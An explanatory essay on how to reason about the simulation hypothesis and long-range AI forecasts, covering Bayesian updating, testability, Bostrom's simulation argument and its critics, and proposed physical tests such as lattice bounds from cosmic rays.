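# Simulation arguments and long-range AI forecasts: why they are hard to test and how to reason about them

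## The two questions and the terms needed to judge them

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. Long-range AI forecasts are predictions, often reaching decades ahead, about when machines will surpass humans and what will follow. The first subject comes from philosophy and the second from computing and public policy. Direct evidence is scarce for both, so a person's conclusions depend heavily on their starting assumptions.

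The first question is whether we live in a computer simulation. The second is when machines will be able to do what humans do, or more, and what will happen to us then.

### The simulation hypothesis and the simulation argument

In an excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022) published by Nautilus, the philosopher David Chalmers writes that living in a simulation means that a person's sensory inputs come from the simulation and their actions affect it. This covers very different situations. The hero of the film *The Matrix* has a biological brain outside the simulation, connected to it. Other people might have simulated brains and exist entirely inside the program. A simulation might also cover a whole universe in detail, or only the Earth with a rough sketch of everything beyond. A simulation that approximates some details could leave traces that a flawless one would not.

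The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he describes it as an attempt to show that at least one of three claims is true, only the third of which is that we are almost certainly in a simulation. A person can therefore accept the argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom thinks the argument is basically sound. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number, partly because a number could convey false precision.

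Bostrom's argument grants our ordinary beliefs about the world, then adds premises about what future technology could do. This distinguishes it from Descartes' deceiving demon and the brain in a vat that later philosophers put in the demon's place, which challenge a person to justify those beliefs. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, combines the two lines of thought. He holds that we cannot know we are outside a simulation, which is a much weaker claim than that we are probably in one. Bostrom's argument is crucial to his case because it makes the possibility a serious one, and he thinks the usual replies to scepticism cannot then rule it out.

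### Four kinds of AI forecast

"AI forecast" is a loose term for at least four kinds of claim, which differ in how they resolve. A forecast question resolves when an observed outcome settles it.

A forecast of a benchmark score is the easiest to settle. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so if someone predicts that a model will score above 90 percent on a named test by next December, somebody else can run the test and check. Even if the score means little, for instance because the model saw the answers in training, it still shows whether the forecast came true.

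Forecasting the date of a capability takes more care, because someone has to define the capability first. Two people who agree about the technology may still name very different years for "machines that can do any office job" if one means a laboratory demonstration and the other means a product that costs less than a worker's wage.

Forecasts of AI's social effects are hard to test because they make causal claims. Testing a forecast that AI will add five percentage points to unemployment would require comparing the actual rate with the rate in a world without AI, which nobody will observe. A forecaster can instead predict the unemployment rate itself, which can be checked against published statistics, but the result won't show how much of the rate is due to AI.

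Last, some people forecast the chance of catastrophe, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it does not, neither a 10 percent forecast nor a one-in-a-thousand forecast will have been proven wrong.

People often reason from benchmark scores to capabilities, then to effects, then to catastrophe, and they add assumptions at every step. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore only weak evidence of skill at predicting the rest.

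### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8. A prior is the credence a person holds before receiving a given piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that most philosophers in the Bayesian tradition agree on how evidence should change a credence but disagree about which priors are reasonable.

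The rule for the change goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, it is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), where the upright bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and replacing H with not-H gives the formula for P(not-H | E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), so nobody has to work out how probable the evidence was overall.

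Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, that machines will be able to run a large company unaided within ten years. An early sign would be an AI system running a small shop at a profit for a year. She thinks this has a 50 percent chance of happening soon if her hypothesis is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 50/5, or 10. When it happens, she multiplies her odds by 10 to get 10:9, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 9), or about 53 percent.

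When the prior is lower, the same ratio leads to a much lower final probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using US deaths in 2000. Roughly 0.9 percent of Americans died that year. Of those who died, 57 percent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 percent of those who lived. A randomly chosen American was therefore about ten times more likely to be 75 or older if they died than if they lived. But learning that the person was 75 or older raises the probability that they died only from 0.9 to 8.2 percent.

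In that case anyone can look up the likelihoods. According to the encyclopedia entry, people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood if they know an objective chance or a frequency, or if the hypothesis logically implies the evidence. The forecaster with the shop had none of these. Her likelihoods of 50 and 5 percent were judgments, and a colleague who put them at 30 and 20 percent would have gotten a ratio of 1.5 from the same event and barely changed their forecast.

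### What makes a claim hard to test

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers describes the perfect simulation hypothesis, on which the simulation reproduces physics without any error. A woman walking in a forest has a credence of 10 percent in that hypothesis. The trees would look the same to her whether or not the forest were part of a perfect simulation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds remain 1 to 9. A companion who started with odds of 9 to 1 also stays there, and inspecting more of the forest would not bring the two closer. If they had instead found three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each, her odds would have risen to 1,000 to 9 and her companion's to 9,000 to 1, and both would be more than 99 percent sure.

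We can therefore call a claim hard to test when every observation people can realistically make has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so that their beliefs stay close to their priors. How hard it is to test depends on the rival hypothesis and the instruments people have. A separate difficulty, easily confused with this one, is that an observation might well discriminate between the hypotheses but nobody can say by how much, as in the shop example.

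Some philosophers would deny that the ratio in the forest is 1. Christopher Peacocke argues that seeing a cube is evidence that there is a cube, and that there would be no cube in a simulation. If the walker's evidence is "there is a real tree here", and not merely "it looks as if there is a tree", a simulation could not have produced it. Chalmers replies with a case in which a reliable authority reports that half the world's population, chosen at random, has taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. If you then seem to see a cat, you should be only 50 percent confident that it is real, even if it is. This reply is persuasive when a person has good reason to think that deceived observers are common, but much weaker otherwise, so it depends on the simulation argument to supply that reason.

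Karl Popper's better-known standard, from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), is falsifiability, which holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. In Bayes' rule, a falsifying observation has probability zero under the hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is zero and the odds fall to zero. Popper's test covers only outright refutation, while likelihood ratios also measure weaker evidence against a claim and evidence in its favour.

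The simulation hypothesis does badly by Popper's standard. It resembles the claim that a black swan exists somewhere, which one sighting would prove but no finite search could refute. Chalmers argues in the Nautilus excerpt that nobody could prove they are outside a simulation, because simulators could simulate the proof. Strong evidence that we are in one is easy to imagine. For example, the simulators could turn the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air or show us the source code. Bostrom imagines a window popping up that says you are living in a simulation, and concludes that the hypothesis is testable in the sense that possible observations would raise or lower its probability.

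He is right about that. If a window would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, its absence must be some evidence against it, though possibly very little. Suppose one simulation in a thousand would reveal itself during a person's lifetime, and that no such message would ever appear outside a simulation. A lifetime without one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.999, and a credence of 10 percent falls to 9.99 percent. Bostrom also describes indirect evidence. Because he thinks at least one of his three claims must be true, evidence against the other two supports the simulation hypothesis, and a discovery that advanced civilizations nearly always destroy themselves would count against it. The strength of this indirect evidence depends on whether his argument is sound.

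Forecasts of catastrophe are similarly hard to test, because no outcome contradicts a 10 percent chance. Suppose a pessimist gives AI catastrophe by 2050 a 10 percent chance, an optimist gives it 1 percent, and 2050 arrives safely. The optimist had given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the pessimist 90 percent, so the ratio in the optimist's favour is 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind about who judged the danger better.

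It also matters whether a claim can never be checked or can only be checked later, a difference the word "untestable" obscures. The perfect simulation hypothesis comes close to being a claim that no observation could ever bear on, if we set aside Bostrom's indirect route. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that when people ask whether he believes he is in one, he asks whether they mean a simulation he could learn about from empirical facts. If they don't, he has other things to worry about. By contrast, a forecast that machines will reach some capability by 2040 is uncertain now but will be settled then.

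Some checks would come too late to act on. If the claim is that humans will lose control of an AI system, the observation that confirms it is the disaster itself. Whether a check comes too late also depends on how long the remedy takes. If a danger is forecast for 2040 and the safeguard takes ten years to build, waiting until 2040 to see whether the danger is real means starting ten years late. An earlier sign with a likelihood ratio well away from 1 would help, provided people agreed beforehand on what that sign would be.

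Most AI forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong, so forecasters can build a record and learn from their errors, but the simulation hypothesis may never be settled, and nobody has a record of earlier cases to consult.

### Self-locating belief

Both questions also involve self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is within the world, rather than about what the world is like. A complete description of the world would not settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the subject with a story about the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe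 that *he* was making a mess. The entry compares a self-locating belief to the "you are here" arrow on a map.

People can have credences about their own place in the world. The philosopher Emily Adlam's article *Questioning Self-Location* describes a case in which someone makes seven duplicates of you, each with a different hair colour, and destroys the original. You wake up as one of the duplicates. Until you see a mirror, you may know everything about the procedure and still be unsure what colour your hair is. The simulation question can take the same form. A person might know that the world contains one unsimulated human history and a thousand simulated ones that feel the same from the inside, and still have to decide how confident to be that they live in the unsimulated one.

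For AI forecasts, the uncertainty is about our location in time, such as whether we live early or late in human history, or near a turning point in it. Self-locating information of this kind usually comes with information about the world. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) gives the example of a passenger on a long flight who learns that it is now 6 p.m. and so also learns that the plane lands after 6 p.m. Similarly, a forecaster who finds that it is 2040 and that the predicted machine does not exist also learns that the machine will arrive after 2040 or never.

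### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer can estimate fairly well from past records how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations like this, in which people know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know this, usually because there are too few similar cases to form a group.

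*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines a broader term, "deep uncertainty". (This Popper is Steven, not the philosopher.) It applies when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Including disagreement adds to Knight's account, because a group can be in deep uncertainty even if each party has a precise probability in mind, provided that those probabilities conflict and nothing available will reconcile them.

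AI forecasts lie at different points between risk and deep uncertainty. Next year's score on an established benchmark is fairly close to Knight's risk, because forecasters can extrapolate from earlier scores. The chance of catastrophe meets all three RAND conditions for deep uncertainty because researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, have no past frequency from which to estimate its probability, and differ on how much weight to give the loss of future generations. The simulation hypothesis is at least as deeply uncertain, because nobody has examined a set of worlds and counted the simulated ones.

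Knight also observed that people use numbers even so. Someone facing a single decision tends to express an opinion as a probability and then "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. Some philosophers prefer to give a range, called an imprecise credence, in such cases. An insurer's 1 percent for a house fire and a forecaster's 1 percent for human extinction are the same number, but only the insurer can support it with records of past claims.

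## Bostrom's simulation argument, premise by premise

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) reasons from what future civilizations could build, since nobody has counted simulated worlds. He calls a civilization "posthuman" if it has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and available resources allow, and he uses "ancestor-simulation" for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. He argues that a posthuman civilization could run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations. Most people with experiences like ours therefore live in simulations, unless almost no civilization becomes posthuman or almost no posthuman civilization wants to run ancestor-simulations. Anyone who knew that most such people live in simulations should conclude that they probably do too.

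### Could a computer have experiences?

The argument starts from substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the system carries out the right computations. Bostrom assumes this without arguing for it, but he needs only the modest claim that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational structure of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses. He does not claim that any machine that behaves like a human is conscious.

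Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues against taking the simulation possibility seriously, partly because he suspects that consciousness is biological. He favours the view that experience depends on electrical oscillations in neurons, which involve ions moving across cell membranes. A computer could represent these oscillations without containing them, much as a weather model represents rain.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a running computer affect one another, so the computer can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations and not merely describe it. The disagreement is about whether experience comes from the pattern or from the ions. Chalmers uses a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons with other parts that preserve the higher-level activity. He thinks her experience would be unlikely to fade while she kept behaving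 normally. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could make the replacement without changing her behaviour. Chalmers suspects that engineers may manage it in the coming decades, which would provide some evidence, but for now people can reasonably disagree. Someone who is 50 percent confident that a computer could be conscious cannot consistently be more than 50 percent confident that they are a wholly simulated person.

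### How much computing would it take?

Bostrom cites an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, built using only design principles that engineers already understand. He cites two estimates for the human brain. The first, about 10^14 operations per second, scales up from the contrast-enhancing tissue in the retina, whose function researchers have reproduced on computers. The second, between 10^16 and 10^17, multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire.

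From these he estimates that simulating all human mental history would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), gave a range ten times lower, 10^32 to 10^35. Even the published range looks a little low. A hundred billion people who each live for fifty years, at about 30 million seconds a year, live a total of 1.5 × 10^20 seconds. Multiplying by 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. This hardly matters to the argument, because even at the highest estimate the planet-sized computer could run about 67,000 human histories every second.

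These figures cover only brains. Bostrom argues that simulating the surroundings would add little, because simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, compress distant stars and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked. Computers are an exception. People can check their results, so the simulation might have to model them at the level of individual logic elements. If somebody noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

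Vazza argued in 2025 that astrophysical limits make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom answers that this assumes a simulation of everything in full detail, which his argument does not require. However, Chalmers points out in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that scientists might be able to detect a simulation's shortcuts. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and a simplified model of one might leave subtly different traces that they could later find. Simulators could take more shortcuts if they also controlled who observed what, and when. Separately, Birch objects that the argument undermines its own evidence, since simulated people would be estimating computing power from simulated physics.

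### The fraction formula

What a civilization could run tells us little about what it would run. Bostrom's formula therefore has three inputs:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of those posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations, or have members with both the wish and the means.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

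The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

The product f_P f_I N is the average number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one, and the 1 stands for the unsimulated history. Suppose there are 100 civilizations, f_P and f_I are both 0.1, and N is 1,000. Ten civilizations become posthuman, and one of those ten runs 1,000 simulations. That makes 1,000 simulated histories and 100 unsimulated ones, so the fraction of people who live in simulations, f_sim, is 1,000/1,100, or about 91 percent, even though only one of the 100 civilizations runs any simulations.

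The product must be below 1 to keep f_sim under 50 percent and below 1/9 to keep it under 10 percent. The table shows how large the share of civilizations that both become posthuman and run simulations (f_P × f_I) can be before f_sim passes each level.

| Simulated fraction stays at or below | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
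| 10% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 9 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 99 million | 1 in 99 billion |

We have no data for any of the three inputs. We know of only one human-level civilization, our own, and it has not reached the posthuman stage, so we cannot estimate f_P from past cases. We have never observed a posthuman civilization, so any value for f_I is a guess about what beings unlike us would want. We can use engineering estimates to judge how large N could be, but not to find its actual value.

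### The three alternatives

If N is extremely large, at least one of these claims must be true:

1. Almost no human-level civilizations ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on N being large. If N is only 1,000 and f_P and f_I are both 3 percent, the product of all three numbers is 0.9 and f_sim is 47 percent, so none of the three claims is clearly true.

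The claim that almost no civilization becomes posthuman could be true even if we don't die out soon. Bostrom notes that humanity might stay near its present level for a long time before going extinct, or that technological civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies behind. The claim that almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations is stronger than it looks, because one wealthy enthusiast might be able to run a great many of them. Nearly every posthuman civilization would have to lack such people or reliably stop them.

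Chalmers thinks the list is too short. He calls anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people a "sim blocker", and adds several, including the possibilities that simulated people cannot be conscious and that simulating them takes too much computing power. Posthumans might also create more unsimulated people like us than simulated ones, for instance by re-enacting human history with biological organisms on other planets. Or we might be the only humanlike civilization in the galaxy and happen never to run a simulation. That last possibility weakens Bostrom's suggestion that a lack of simulations would require many civilizations to share the same fate or tastes, because it involves only one civilization.

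### From the fraction to a credence

Suppose that 99 percent of people with experiences like ours do live in simulations. To conclude that you should be 99 percent confident that you are one of them, you need a further principle. Bostrom calls his a "bland indifference principle". Let x be the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. If you know x, and nothing about your own experiences makes them more or less likely to be simulated than other people's, your credence that you live in a simulation should equal x. In symbols:

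Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom supports the principle with an analogy. Suppose x percent of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, which has no visible effects and no known link to any observable characteristic. If you have not had your DNA sequenced, you should be x percent confident that you carry it. This holds even though carriers have different lives and minds, so Bostrom concludes that the principle applies even if simulated people's experiences differ from yours. He also imagines everybody betting on whether they live in a simulation. If almost everybody does, and everybody bets that they do, almost everybody wins.

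The same reasoning applies to the objection that we might live before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom agrees that this is possible. But if simulated people will eventually far outnumber unsimulated people, and nobody can tell which generation they belong to, almost everyone who guesses that they are early will be wrong.

The principle applies only to uncertainty about which observer you are. It does not require you to spread your credence equally over every set of hypotheses you cannot choose between. That broader rule leads to well-known paradoxes.

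### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, grants that conscious simulated people, whom he calls Sims, will probably far outnumber humans. He objects to treating the fraction of people who are Sims as your credence that you are one. The natural general rule behind this step is that your credence in having any property should equal the fraction of people who have it. As it stands, that rule is plainly false, because you can be confident that you like spaghetti westerns even if few people do.

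Weatherson gives a counterexample to a version of the rule that covers only properties you do not know whether you have. A perfectly rational woman stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about the simulation argument. Anyone who has had almost exactly that experience is a C, and a "suman" is either a human who is a C or a Sim who is not. Since hardly anyone is a C, nearly all Sims are sumans, so if more than 90 percent of people are Sims, more than 85 percent are sumans. The rule would make her more than 90 percent confident that she is a Sim and more than 85 percent confident that she is a suman, and therefore at least 75 percent confident that she is both. But a Sim who is a suman is not a C, so she would have to be at least 75 percent confident that she did not have the experience she knows she had.

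One could say that the rule doesn't apply to any property that her evidence bears on in this way. For example, she knows that if she is a suman, she is a human one. But this restriction would also stop her from applying the rule to being a Sim, because she knows that if she is a Sim, she is one who is a C.

The remaining option is to apply the rule to her credences before she has any evidence, and to claim that none of her evidence bears on whether she is a Sim. Weatherson sees no good reason to accept this second claim. According to externalism about evidence, a person who sees a table may have evidence that a Sim lacks, as in Peacocke's example of the cube. And having no reason to think an experience is more likely for humans than for Sims does not give us a reason to think it is equally likely for both. He concludes that a person can rationally be very confident that she is human even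 if she knows that most people like her are Sims.

In a 2005 reply, Bostrom explains how his argument's empirical premises distinguish it from the brain in a vat. He notes that if only a tiny fraction of people were brains in vats, we would have no serious reason to worry about being among them, whereas simulated people may be in the majority. This matters for externalism because evidence that lets you dismiss a bare possibility may not be enough once you know that most people are in that situation.

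Chalmers's example of a hallucination drug illustrates the same point. He notes that most externalists accept that other information can override perceptual evidence in this way. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, an externalist he cites, holds that you might still *know* that what you see is real, but even she thinks it would be unreasonable to believe it.

Chalmers also restates the principle so that it covers only beings whose experiences are identical to yours. This removes the problem with sumans, because if you are a C, so is everyone in that group, and the sumans among them are the humans. To extend the result to the wider group, Chalmers argues that the expected fraction of Sims is the same in both groups, provided that members of the wider group share every feature of experience that would indicate whether they are simulated.

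Weatherson's point about missing reasons is harder to answer. Geneticists can sequence thousands of people and check whether a stretch of DNA correlates with anything else, but nobody can run such a check on simulated and unsimulated lives. Still, a known and extreme fraction would leave little room for doubt. If 999,999 people in a million were Sims, your experiences would have to be about a million times more likely for a human than for a Sim to give you even odds of being human. Externalists may claim to have evidence that strong, but Chalmers' drug case makes that hard to believe. The argument is weaker in assuming that we could know the fraction.

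### The 2011 repair and Wehr's criticism

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) also reported a mathematical flaw in the formula, which counts histories as though each contained the same average number of people. Suppose there are only two civilizations. One has 990 billion people and never becomes posthuman. The other has 10 billion people before it becomes posthuman, and then runs nine ancestor-simulations of 10 billion people each. The formula gives a product of 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, and a simulated fraction of 82 percent. The actual fraction is 90 billion simulated people out of 1,090 billion, or about 8 percent.

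Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One adds the assumption that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger pre-posthuman populations than those that do. For illustration, they use a factor of one million. If the simulating civilizations had 100 billion people each, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to violate the assumption. At 20 billion people per generation, that would take five million generations, or about 100 million years.

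Their other repair uses what we know about our place in history. They rank the people in each history by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and suppose that your rank is one billion. Each history contains at most one person with that rank, however many people it contains. If most histories with such a person are simulated, you probably live in a simulation.

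Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found mistakes in both repairs when he tried to write them in formal logic. In the worked proof, "very likely" and "almost certainly" mean 99 percent and "extremely small" means 1 percent. The proof also relies on a stronger limit on population differences than the factor of one million that Bostrom and Kulczycki state. Wehr shows that with the stated limit, the conclusion follows only if a "significant number" of ancestor-simulations means about 990 billion. The second alternative then becomes the claim that fewer than 1 percent of posthuman civilizations run that many simulations, which is much easier to believe than that they hardly ever run any.

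The repair based on birth ranks has a similar problem, because it depends on how often people in our position occur in civilizations that run simulations and in those that do not. Wehr adds that we know more about ourselves than our birth rank, such as that we live on one planet with large nuclear arsenals. If that makes our civilization less likely to survive and run simulations, it also makes us less likely to be simulated copies from a civilization that did.

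Wehr's own version uses milder thresholds and needs only 200 simulations. On this version, at least one of the following is true:

- There is at least a 99 percent chance that humanity will be destroyed before the posthuman stage.
- You are more likely than not to be simulated.
- At least as many posthuman civilizations run fewer than 200 ancestor-simulations as run 200 or more.
- People in our position are more common in civilizations that run fewer than 200.

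The argument therefore survives in a less dramatic form. The hardware could handle the larger number, since a planet-sized computer could run a trillion histories in about half a year even at the highest computing requirement estimated above. But someone would have to want to run a trillion of them, or at least 200, and Wehr doubts many civilizations would. He expects the main difficulty to be designing even one convincing simulation, and thinks most people in such a civilization would consider it deeply unethical to recreate the suffering in human history.

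### Would anyone run the simulations?

Bostrom finds the ethical objection to running ancestor-simulations inconclusive, because people generally regard humanity's existence as good, and because a moral consensus against them would still have to be enforceable. He takes more seriously the idea that posthumans might find ancestor-simulations scientifically useless and have better ways to amuse themselves. Chalmers thinks posthumans would have the same motives as people who run simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction.

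Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, argues that self-preservation would stop civilizations from creating simulated people. If simulated people can run simulations, there may be many levels of simulation, all of which depend on computers at the unsimulated level. Those computers have finite capacity, so at some point one more simulation would overload them, and everyone in every simulation could cease to exist. A civilization that does not know whether it is simulated therefore takes a risk whenever it creates simulated people. It may cause the overload itself, or the people it creates may do so by running further simulations. The civilization simulating it might also shut it down as a precaution. Harris builds on Preston Greene, who described this termination risk in 2020.

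Harris considers the objection that humans have been reckless about climate change and nuclear weapons. He replies that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country gains by doing what harms everyone, whereas any civilization can protect itself from this risk by not running simulations. Cheaper computing would not reassure anyone either, because a simulated civilization would be measuring the resources of its own world, not those of the computers running the simulation.

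One way to reduce the danger is Bostrom's suggestion that simulators could prevent simulated civilizations from using too much computing power. Most civilizations would then be simulated but would never run simulations themselves. A cautious civilization could impose this rule on the people it creates, but it would still have to worry about whoever might be running its own world.

Harris gives a good reason for many civilizations to abstain, but the formula requires nearly all of them to. If one civilization in ten becomes posthuman and each interested one runs a million simulations, the simulated fraction stays under 10 percent only when fewer than about one posthuman civilization in 900,000 is interested. Harris can reply that every civilization can follow the same reasoning, so their decisions may go the same way. That makes near-universal restraint more plausible than if each civilization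 chose independently, but it does not show that restraint would be complete enough.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom argues only for the three-way conclusion, not that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" between the three alternatives. Harris reports that Bostrom gave the simulation hypothesis a probability of about 20 percent in a 2005 essay, and that Chalmers suggests about 25 percent. Bostrom does conclude that unless we live in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation.

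Chalmers points out that even the three-way conclusion does not strictly follow in its usual wording, which is that either something prevents simulated people from becoming the majority or we should be highly confident that we are simulated. If nothing prevents this but we don't know that, we could reasonably think it unlikely that we are simulated. The premises instead show that we should be highly confident in the whole either-or claim that something prevents simulated people from becoming the majority or we are simulated.

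Other philosophers have tried to argue for the stronger claim directly. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, accepts that we have little reason to think that most people are simulated, and asks instead what a person should expect if she supposes that she is *not* simulated. Suppose she would then think it 90 percent likely that there are no simulated people like her and 10 percent likely that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like her is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. For every nine parts of credence she gives to being unsimulated in a world without simulations, she gives one part to being unsimulated in a world with them. But in a world with them she is 100 times likelier to be simulated than not, so she gives 100 parts to being simulated. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a probability of about 91 percent.

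If she had instead assigned the two worlds 90 and 10 percent without first supposing that she is unsimulated, her credence in being simulated would be 0.1 × 100/101, or about 10 percent. Thomas starts by supposing that we are unsimulated because our evidence about computing and human psychology is evidence about the unsimulated world only if we live in it. Someone who starts instead with a credence about how many simulated people there are can resist his conclusion, but would need some other basis for that credence.

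## What physical observation can say about whether the world is simulated

The arguments so far all depend on how many simulated people there are, which nobody can count. Some physicists have tried to avoid the counting by looking for traces that a simulation's machinery would leave in the world, or by arguing that no machine could produce a world like ours. Each of them has had to start by guessing how the simulators work.

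### A grid in the cosmic rays

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the universe. To calculate how the strong nuclear force acts among protons and neutrons, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The points are a fraction of a femtometre apart (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the size of a proton), and the whole grid is a few femtometres wide. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people inside a much larger simulation of the same kind would see. They assumed the simulators use a cubic grid and place particles on it in the way that takes the least computation, without the corrections physicists now routinely add to reduce the grid's effects.

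A grid makes some directions different from others. The effect is negligible for a particle whose wavelength is much longer than the grid spacing, but it grows as the two become similar. For a massless particle with energy E and momentum components k_x, k_y and k_z, on a grid with spacing b, the relation is

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2)

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant both equal 1. At low energies this gives the same result in every direction. But a squared sine cannot exceed 1, so each direction has a maximum energy. It is about 1.76/b for a particle moving along the edges of the cubes and about 2.63/b for one moving along their long diagonals, which is half as much again.

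The best place to look for signs of a grid is in cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles ever detected. Their numbers drop sharply above a certain energy, as physicists expect, because protons above that energy lose some of it in collisions with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. A coarse grid would impose a lower maximum energy, ruling out particles that detectors do record. Beane and colleagues conclude that the grid spacing can be at most about 10^-12 femtometres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. They put the drop at about 6 × 10^20 electronvolts, while Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, put it near 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. But the bound is a round number between the spacings these two figures imply. Measurements of the muon's magnetism gave a bound nearly 3,000 times weaker.

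If the spacing is close to the bound, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. This pattern would be strong evidence of a grid but weaker evidence of a simulation, because space might consist of discrete points without anyone having programmed it. The University of Portsmouth's *How to test if we're living in a computer simulation* has the same problem. It treats the smallest units of energy and matter as pixels and the speed of light as a processor's speed limit. These features support the simulation hypothesis only if they are less likely in an unsimulated universe, and nobody knows how likely they are there.

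If the pattern is absent, the grid may simply be finer. The computing needed for calculations like these grows with the sixth power of the fineness, so making the spacing ten times smaller takes a million times as much computing, but that matters only if the simulators are short of computing power. They might also have built a better simulation, with the usual corrections, which would hide much of the evidence. Beane and colleagues think all but the earliest universe simulations would probably include these corrections. They also point out that simulators with finite resources must still use some spacing, so discovery remains possible in principle.

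### Rendering on demand

*On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the simulators save computing power in a different way, by working out part of the world only when information about it becomes available to a conscious observer. Some video games similarly generate a landscape only when a player arrives.

Campbell and colleagues propose to test whether the world is simulated with the double-slit experiment, in which physicists send particles such as photons through a barrier with two slits. If nothing registers which slit each particle takes, the spots on the screen behind the barrier build up into bright and dark bands, as overlapping waves would produce. If a detector registers the slit, the bands disappear. Campbell and colleagues suggest that detection alone is not enough to make the bands disappear, and that an observer must also be able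 to find out the path.

In the simplest proposed test, experimenters leave the detectors on but unplug the recorder. In another, they save the slit data and the screen data on separate USB drives, destroy half of the slit drives at random, and only then look at the screen data. If the hypothesis is right, interference bands should appear whenever the slit data was never recorded or no longer exists. Ordinary quantum theory predicts no bands in either test, because the particle has already left a trace of its path in the detector, whether or not anyone can read it.

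These two tests are useful because the hypotheses predict different results. Bands would be a major finding, but they would also fit an older idea, associated with John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, which doesn't require simulators. Finding no bands would count against this particular kind of rendering, but not against a simulation that calculates what every detector registers or one that follows the equations of quantum theory.

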